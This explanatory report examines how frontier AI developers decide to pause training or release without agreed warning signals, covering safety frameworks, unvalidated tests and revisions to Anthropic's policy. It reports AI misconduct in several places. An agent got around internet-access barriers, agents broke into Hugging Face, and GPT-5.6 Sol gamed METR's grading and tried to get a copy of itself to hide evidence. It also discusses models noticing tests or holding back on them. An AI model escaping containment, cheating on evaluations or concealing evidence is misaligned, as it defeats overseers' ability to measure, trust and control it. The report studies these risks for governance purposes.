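# How frontier AI developers trigger deployment pauses when there is no agreed warning sign

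## What a pause commitment is and what sets it off

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable AI models after an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got around the barriers meant to keep it off the internet. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026), the company gave that incident as its reason, not a test score that had crossed a preset threshold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training began again on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access.

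Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have promised in writing to hold back a model, withdraw it or stop work on it if it becomes too dangerous. Such a promise is a pause commitment, and a pause is a temporary stop to a model's training, use inside the company or public release. There is no agreed measurement that shows when a model is close to becoming too dangerous, so developers decide whether to pause based on test results that experts dispute, past incidents, or the judgement of company officers and outside experts.

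### The basic terms

A developer usually puts its pause commitment into a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests its strongest models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company policies in the December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine of them. The thresholds most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

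A trigger is any event, finding or declaration that requires or permits someone to order a pause. It can be a crossed threshold, a test score or a break-in, for example. The difference between requiring and permitting a pause matters a lot to outsiders, because a company that is only permitted to pause breaks no promise if it carries on.

A precursor signal is something that people can observe before a harm and that shows the harm is near. An incident is not necessarily a precursor signal. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI described the September incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones but still an important signal, because it was the first since the company had strengthened its security. It is reasonable to treat the incident as a signal about the company's defences, but there is no long record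 of past cases from which to work out whether a small escape makes a large one more likely the next month.

A declaration is a formal statement by a named person or body that a dangerous condition exists or that nobody can rule it out. In August, OpenAI made the second kind in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra "may meet" Critical, the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's framework. This kind of declaration needs much less proof than a statement that the danger exists, so a developer can make it much earlier. But it need not lead to a pause. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies found in 2025 that their tests could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.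 The companies added safeguards and released the models anyway.

### Where if-then commitments came from

METR says the idea for these policies came from its own work in 2023, and that a company first piloted one that September. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to test their models for severe risks and to put the necessary safeguards in place. Four more have joined since. Detailed policies came more slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, cited three in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 there were twelve.

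The central device is what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. The developer promises in advance that if a model has ability X, the developer will delay release or further development until safeguard Y is in place. His worked example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He calls such an ability a tripwire. A developer whose model has it may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model, or even store it.

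The designers of this kind of promise wanted companies and governments to be able to sign it without settling whether major AI risks are imminent, which Karnofsky observes is a polarised question. Signatories only have to agree that certain situations would call for certain safeguards if they arose. Someone who expects dangerous models in two years, and so thinks the promise will take effect soon, can sign alongside someone who expects none for thirty years and thinks it will require nothing of them. Karnofsky also hoped that companies would try out rules that governments might later enforce, and that a list of safeguards tied to abilities would show developers what they had to build and by when.

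Governments face a similar difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow faster than evidence about their risks arrives. A government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts too early, or leave people exposed if it waits for conclusive data. An if-then commitment seems to resolve this, because the parties agree on the response now without setting a date for it.

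The commitment works well until there is an actual model to assess. Someone then has to decide whether the model has ability X, and people who disagreed about whether danger was near can now disagree about whether this model, with these test results, meets the "if" condition. Karnofsky says the benefit depends on the tripwire being workable as stated and the developer keeping to it. He adds, in a parenthesis, that the commitment probably means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is close. This addition matters because a developer that is not allowed even to store the finished model has to stop before finishing it, and needs a precursor signal to do so.

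### What a developer can pause

A developer can pause public release, internal use or training, and pausing one may not stop the others. A pause of public release withholds a model from customers or withdraws their access to it. This is a sensible response to the concern that outsiders will misuse the model, but it doesn't address theft of the weights or a model that misbehaves on the company's own machines.

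For that last danger, the developer has to pause internal use, so that its staff and automated systems stop running the model. OpenAI has described doing this with a new model built for long tasks, after incidents showed that such a model could learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them. A training pause stops the model from gaining abilities in the first place. The agent in the September incident was in a training run, so withholding a product from customers would not have addressed the problem. Because "deployment" can cover both public release and internal use, a company that announces a "deployment pause" has not made clear what it has stopped.

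In December 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither. By METR's count, Naver and NVIDIA had a stopping condition but no capability threshold that could set it off. These figures count whether a clause exists, regardless of how strong it is. METR has no separate count for internal use, but California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier developers, requires large developers to describe how they review risks when they decide to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

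### From evidence to restart

Between the first sign of trouble and the end of a pause there are five links, and different people act at each.

1. Evidence. Test staff, monitoring software, outside researchers or the victims of an incident supply a finding, such as a score, an alert or a log. It goes to whoever in the company answers for safety.
2. Declaration. A named officer, a committee or an outside body weighs the finding and states that the dangerous condition exists or that nobody can rule it out. The statement goes to the people with power to stop work.
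3. Order to stop. An executive, or an engineer on call if only one run is at stake, instructs staff to halt.
4. Scope. Executives and engineers settle which models and activities the order covers, and therefore what carries on. Their list also fixes what someone will later have to clear for restart.
5. Restart. The staff who made the repairs present their case that they have met the restart condition, which lays down what they must show, and to whom, before work resumes. Someone with authority accepts the case and lifts the order.

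Evidence can enter this chain without leading to a pause. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The following month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the delay came after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff halted it by hand about two and a half hours later. A link in the chain can also be missing. In OpenAI's account of September, the order followed the incident directly, with no declared threshold in between.

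The scope of a pause is hard to determine from outside the company. According to OpenAI's report, the company stopped the affected run, all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and inference (running a trained model) wherever the model could use tools. Kahn reported that Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, wrote that "all inference" for those models remained stopped. Carroll's wording would also cover inference without tools, and it is unclear from the two public statements which scope was in force.

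OpenAI also set its own condition for restarting, which was that it would confirm it had closed the gap and carry out further red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weak points. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to unreleased models and internal records, could test such a claim before work resumes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, partly filled this role in a pilot review earlier in 2026, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

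### Triggers with and without a validated signal

A smoke detector relies on a validated signal, meaning that people have checked the signal against past cases and know its rate of hits and its rate of false alarms, which are alarms raised when there is no danger. Smoke comes before most of the damage that a fire does, manufacturers can light test fires and count how often the alarm sounds, and households supply a long record of false alarms from causes such as burnt toast. A temperature limit in a nuclear reactor is similar, except that much of the evidence comes from physics and laboratory work instead of past cases. Engineers know roughly at what temperature the fuel begins to fail, they set the limit some way below it, and the protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator's decision. Nobody has to agree at the moment of the alarm that the danger is real, because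 the people who wrote the standard used data to settle that question years before.

There are no data to show how well a signal predicts the worst harms in the frontier frameworks. A signal's hit rate is the number of harms it preceded divided by the total number of harms. Nobody has recorded an AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties, so both numbers are zero and the rate is undefined. False alarms are just as hard to count, because if a developer adds safeguards or stops work and no disaster follows, the alarm may have been false or the precaution may have worked. Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to choose a threshold, and a footnote in the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) says there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

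A promise to pause is hard to enforce if nobody agrees on when it applies. The developer writes the condition, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and bears the cost of stopping. If the condition is vague enough, the developer can avoid ever pausing without breaking its promise, by finding each time that the model falls just short. A vague condition also makes it harder for a developer acting in good faith to pause, because it cannot prove to a reluctant board or to its investors that it is time to do so.

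The frameworks' vagueness is not always evasion. A precise threshold based on a measure that nobody has validated may stop harmless models and let a dangerous one through. After a few false alarms, the people in charge will probably start looking for ways to avoid the threshold.

It may be more promising to tie a pause to something easier to check than how close a catastrophe is. OpenAI had a safety case for its training runs, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One of its assumptions was that the model could not reach the live internet. When the agent reached it, the argument no longer held, and anyone could see this without judging how close a disaster was. Even so, OpenAI itself chose to extend the pause beyond the affected run and decided when the repairs were good enough.

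## Why no test result is an agreed warning sign

Developers already test each new model for dangerous abilities, so the simplest pause commitment would name a test and a score. But nobody can say how often such a score would correctly indicate danger. Without that figure, people with the same goals can disagree about whether the same result justifies a pause.

### What validation would take

Validating a test for dangerous models would require knowing its hit rate (the share of dangerous past models it flagged) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless past models it flagged).

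Testers need many cases to estimate either rate reliably. To estimate a false-alarm rate of around 10% to within five percentage points, they need about 140 models known to be harmless. Estimating a hit rate of around 90% with the same precision takes about 140 models known to be dangerous. If one model in fifty is dangerous, testers would have to go through about 7,000 models to find that many.

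There have been no AI catastrophes to count. Researchers could count near misses instead if there were enough of them and people agreed on what they had nearly led to. One person could see the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a near miss for something much worse, while another could see it as an ordinary computer crime that happened to involve AI agents, and there is no record of similar cases to settle the disagreement.

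Other dangerous industries can estimate the risk of disasters by counting smaller failures. Reactor meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to use those failures to estimate the risk of a meltdown. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notes that nuclear risk estimates often rest on historical failure rates, while frontier AI estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers often come from consulting experts. The Forum adds that the most extreme risks typically give no adequate warning before they appear in full, and it sees no historical precedent for AI systems that act against human intentions.

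The tests also become obsolete before anyone can establish a track record for them. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one test, the models had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. A low success rate was supposed to show that a model could not do several hours of software engineering alone. Both models scored above the threshold, and Anthropic declared the test "no longer valid" for that purpose. A replacement test has no track record and is used on different models.

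### A worked example

The missing rates matter so much because dangerous models are presumably rare. Suppose that 2% of models are over the line, and that a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. A flagged model is therefore dangerous with probability

18 / (18 + 98) = 15.5%.

Now suppose nobody has measured the false-alarm rate, and it could be anywhere from 5% to 40%. At 5%, the test flags 49 harmless models, and the probability that a flagged model is dangerous rises to 27%. At 40%, it flags 392, and the probability for the same model with the same score drops to 4.4%. The starting figure of 2% is also a guess. If only 0.5% of models are dangerous, a model flagged by the original test has a 4.3% chance of being dangerous instead of 15.5%.

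The false-alarm rate matters less for interpreting a pass. With the original figures, the test passes 884 models, of which two, or 0.23%, are dangerous. Raising the false-alarm rate to 40% increases that share to only 0.34%. The share depends more on the hit rate, which nobody has measured either.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule for using such a probability is to stop if

p × L > C,

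where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the harm that a pause would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of pausing. The same rule says to stop whenever p is greater than C/L. If the harm is twenty times the cost, so that L = 20C, the line is 5%.

Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about the pause. One thinks the test raises false alarms for 10% of harmless models, calculates a 15.5% chance of danger and votes to stop. The other thinks the rate is 40%, calculates a 4.4% chance and votes to carry on. They give the same weight to the harm and the cost, and either would switch votes if shown that the true rate was on the other side of about 35%, where the answer changes. Because the test is unvalidated, nobody can show them the true rate, and each may come to suspect the other of being reckless or timid.

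The rule leaves a lot out. It treats the decision as a choice between stopping and carrying on, though a developer can also add safeguards and release the model. It measures harm and cost on the same scale, and it assumes the decision-maker cares only about the average outcome, with no extra weight on avoiding the worst one. It adds everyone's losses together, though the developer bears much of C and the public would suffer most of L. It also doesn't count what a developer might learn during a pause, which can justify a short stop even when p is below the threshold.

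People are most likely to dispute the assumption that the pause avoids the harm. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the pause may have avoided very little. If it avoids only half the harm, L falls from 20C to 10C and the line rises from 5% to 10%.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or 270

The score on a real test can also be in doubt. METR's time horizon is one of the most closely watched measures of what AI agents can do. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. A long horizon matters for safety because a model that can work alone for weeks might be able to automate AI research, one of the abilities that frameworks most often cover.

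In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would later grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

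The result depends on what one does with these attempts:

- METR's standard method counts them as failures, and gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.
- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that range is about five and a half years of full-time work.

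METR does not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement, though there is a case for each way of counting. Counting a stolen answer as a failure seems fair because the model has not done the task. There is also a case for counting it as a success, because the model has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, which may matter more than the task to someone worried about dangerous abilities. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

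METR had measured an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, more successfully. It put the model's time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 162 minutes, which is imprecise but usable. Since then, models have begun to become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few successes through luck or cheating can change the result substantially.

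METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol does not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This judgement seems sensible, but another expert could weigh the same evidence differently, and some of that evidence came from the company being assessed. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and it warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

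### Models that notice the test

A model can also notice that it is being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" (a grasp of its own circumstances) in GPT-5.6 Sol and saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. METR gave no figure for how often this happened.

A model that is aware it is being tested may score above its real ability by working out how the grading operates, or below it by holding back. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol held back, but holding back is the more worrying possibility because it lowers the test's hit rate, which makes a pass less reassuring. If the hit rate in the worked example fell from 90% to 30%, the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous would rise roughly sevenfold, from 0.23% to about 1.6%.

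Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, are hard to interpret because a fall in recorded misbehaviour could mean that the model behaves better or that it hides misbehaviour better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks that testing a model before release cannot establish why recorded misbehaviour fell, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

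### From written tests to the laboratory

Biology is the field where researchers have come closest so far to checking test scores against a real outcome. AI models now beat experts on many written biology tests, but it is unclear whether this means they could help an amateur make a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed eight developers' biological tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation. They concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous". Written questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, such as manual skill and access to equipment.

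Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could also use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

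Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. Both predictions were much too high, and the gap they expected did not appear.

Nine successes in total are too few to show that the worry about novices was unfounded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times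 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people or helped them a great deal.

The participants' experience partly suggests why high scores did not carry over. They could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a novice could not easily spot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI users became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

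Two features of the trial limit its use to a developer deciding about a model today. The researchers supplied a stocked laboratory and broke the work into separate tasks, so they did not test whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete the whole project. The models also date from mid-2025, and they changed during the study, with participants gaining access to GPT-5 only on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. The paper appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial.

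### "Cannot rule out" in place of a positive finding

Anthropic made that decision without finding that the model was dangerous. Its system card distinguishes rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which aim to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are much harder to run because they typically need trials with people. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

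The threshold in question was the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical education who want to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model over it needs a package of stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, which includes filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic ran several biological tests, with lines drawn for each:

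| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan for acquiring a weapon, score with the model compared with score without | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant additional risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Under 50% rules the ability out, over 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average score, 22.1% | Above the line, as was the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
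| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better on 17 |

The results were mixed. The model scored above the rule-in line on one virology task, in the undecided zone on the other, and well below the line on the weapons questions. Passing the image questions did not show that the model had reached the threshold, because a model that Anthropic had already judged to be below it had passed them too.

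The written plan's ratio of 2.53 is below the 2.8 line, but the margin of error is too wide for this to be a clear pass. Anthropic ran the trial with groups of only 8 to 10 people, and the average scores were 25% without the model and 63% with it, each plus or minus 13 points. If both scores are off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, and 6.3 is above both lines. Anthropic said the result was close enough that it could not rule the ability out.

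The lines are also open to question. Ho and Berg could not tell where the figures of 2.8 and 5 came from, and pointed out that five times a score of 25% is 125%, which may not be a possible score. The lines also did not settle the matter by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, both in the undecided zone, and Anthropic concluded from the evidence as a whole that the model was below the threshold.

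Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards and said that it did not know whether the model needed them. Anthropic explained at the time that its policy requires these safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, and that the company might remove the safeguards if further study showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

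OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the model "High" for biological and chemical danger, which OpenAI defines as being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

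ChatGPT agent scored only slightly better than earlier models overall. It was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments, and although it beat the other models on questions about laboratory protocols, it still fell short of the median expert. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found it roughly level with OpenAI's earlier model o3, except on tasks that required gathering material from many sources. It answered four of ten hard questions of that sort correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI argued that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the High level, and that small improvements can add up to move a model past a threshold. This is a good reason not to judge each model only against the one before.

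If Anthropic and OpenAI had waited for a positive finding, they would have needed something like the novice trial, and even that trial did not produce a clear answer. The "cannot rule out" standard also keeps developers from using uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. Outsiders have generally approved. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible, though they did not show that it was real. *Risky Business*, a report from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach a model for other developers.

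The pause rule helps explain why both companies could act on such weak evidence, and why neither paused. Safeguards are much cheaper than stopping. Anthropic expected its filters to add only moderate computing costs and to block some legitimate questions. If safeguards cost a tenth as much as a pause and avoid half the harm, then with L = 20C they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Every estimate for a flagged model in the worked example, from 4.3% to 27%, is above that line, so the people who disagreed about the pause would agree about the safeguards, though they would still have no way to agree on a pause.

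Some developers set an alert below the threshold to get an earlier and more graded signal. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had crossed its early-warning line for cyberattacks. Google thought that a version released within months might reach the full threshold, and it sped up its work on safeguards. The paper recommends such safety margins, and recommends that independent bodies help set the thresholds so that companies do not decide alone what is safe enough. Independence would help with the conflict of interest, but it would not settle how wide the margin should be, and a wide margin flags more harmless models. If a lower line catches 99% of dangerous models but also flags 40% of harmless ones, a flagged model in the worked example has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, which is just too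 low to justify the pause.

More seriously, "cannot rule out" only works once. Three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and gave its reasoning version the same High rating, in almost the same words. The two ratings show that OpenAI could not exclude the danger in either case, but not which model was more dangerous or by how much. Once a model is strong enough to pass the rule-out tests, its stronger successors will normally pass them too. In the worked example, the test would then flag every model, dangerous or harmless, so a flagged model would have a 2% chance of being dangerous, the same as the estimate before the test.

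The same thing happens when a developer moves on to a higher threshold. OpenAI relied on "cannot rule out" again in 2026 for Astra's cyber rating. That year, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another of its thresholds, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised not to rely on those judgements alone, and to publish a written assessment of sabotage risk for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The common capability measures that have been proposed would let people rank strong models, but would not show where on the scale the danger begins.

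## What the companies' frameworks say starts a pause

Few developers have written a test score into a pause commitment, because no score has an agreed meaning. Most instead describe a dangerous ability or a missing safeguard in words, and their own staff decide whether a model fits the description. The wording determines whether the company must pause or may choose to, what it has to stop, and how easily it can conclude that the condition has not been met.

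The wording also keeps changing. Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The latest appears to be version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

### The written conditions

The table gives the main conditions in six companies' frameworks. All the entries except Anthropic's describe editions from 2024 and 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

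| Developer and edition | Condition | What the developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that could automate AI research, with no strong argument that it is safe, in two situations that depend on competitors | Development and deployment |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model at the High level without adequate safeguards | Release |
| | A model at the Critical level, before OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Further development |
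| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A model sets off an early alert before safeguards are ready | Development or release, unless the company adds other checks |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe | Release |
| | A model would uniquely enable someone to cause one | Development |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A model crosses a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Release |
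| xAI, August 2025 | Running a system any longer would make a catastrophe materially more likely | The running system, temporarily |

OpenAI has to halt development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind's 2024 wording was looser. The company would put work on hold or add checks, such as more precise alerts, so it could keep its commitment without stopping any work. Anthropic writes that it "will delay" its work in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

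Meta's condition for stopping development also depends on competitors, though less explicitly. It applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning that nothing else would enable it. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that its own is not unique.

### Evidence and interpretation

Most frameworks start from what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, describes the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Test results and records of what the model has done on real systems can both serve as evidence. Someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which are well protected. If a model broke into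 four out of ten well-protected systems, two competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it was Critical.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers but still leaves much to judgement. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, meaning that the company sees or expects progress at both double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase.

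Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At twice that rate, the yearly gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Nobody can directly observe how fast progress would have been without automation. Suppose a chip shortage halves the normal yearly gain, and AI tools then double the reduced rate. The overall pace would look normal despite AI's effect. In the July version, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed in a case like this, because the trend might continue for as long as other factors offset the help from AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

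Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026, the threshold covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. The newer threshold therefore includes less destructive weapons but requires the model to contribute more, so a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

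Some developers set an early alert below the threshold, as Google did with the cyber alert that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview set off. These alerts are usually based on a test score. The company uses its judgment to decide how far below the threshold to place the alert and what to do once a model reaches it.

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between the models the company tested and the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. It also admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer.

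In the same revision, Anthropic downgraded another trigger. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require them, so it turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation. That decision may well have been right, and a company should be able to fix a badly placed threshold. But outsiders have little way to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or loosening a rule to accommodate its next model.

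Conditions about missing safeguards are easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can establish whether a monitoring system was running during a training run without knowing how dangerous the model is. Establishing whether the monitoring was good enough is harder. Under OpenAI's condition for the Critical level, the company also writes the standard its safeguards must meet, so it can end a halt by writing that standard and then judging that its safeguards meet it.

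The broadest condition is a judgement that the overall risk is unacceptable. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it must explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks. This judgement can take into account test results, the state of the safeguards and competitors' behaviour. Anthropic has set no level of risk that is automatically too high, so the outcome depends heavily on who weighs the evidence, normally the chief executive and one other officer. If their case relies heavily on other companies' models imposing similar risks anyway, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

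### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2026

The best-known promise to pause was in Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023. The company committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to protect them, regardless of what other developers did.

Later versions kept the basic rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy or store a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic described this approach as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

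Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer with a model over one of the thresholds make a strong argument that the model will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic says it will work towards these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

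A duty to delay survives in an appendix on competitors. It applies only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one over the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses only a weapons threshold therefore never sets it off, though Anthropic plans specific safeguards for such a model. The duty works like this:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it must do with a highly capable model |
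|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that all those who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| One of them cannot make such an argument, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing in the appendix requires a delay |

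Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do all its research, and a competitor with poor security is three months behind. Anthropic could not claim either that no competitor will soon have such a model or that its competitors have strong safety measures, so it would have no duty to delay. People also worry most about a race in this situation, because two companies are close in capability and at least one is neglecting security.

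Anthropic has not defined what counts as a significant lead. Its duty to stop work depends on having that lead, so if a competitor catches up during a pause, Anthropic may start again even if no one has made the model safer.

In 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under the new appendix, uncertainty can also leave Anthropic free to continue, if it cannot tell how close its competitors are or how good their safeguards are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and says it will use its best judgement.

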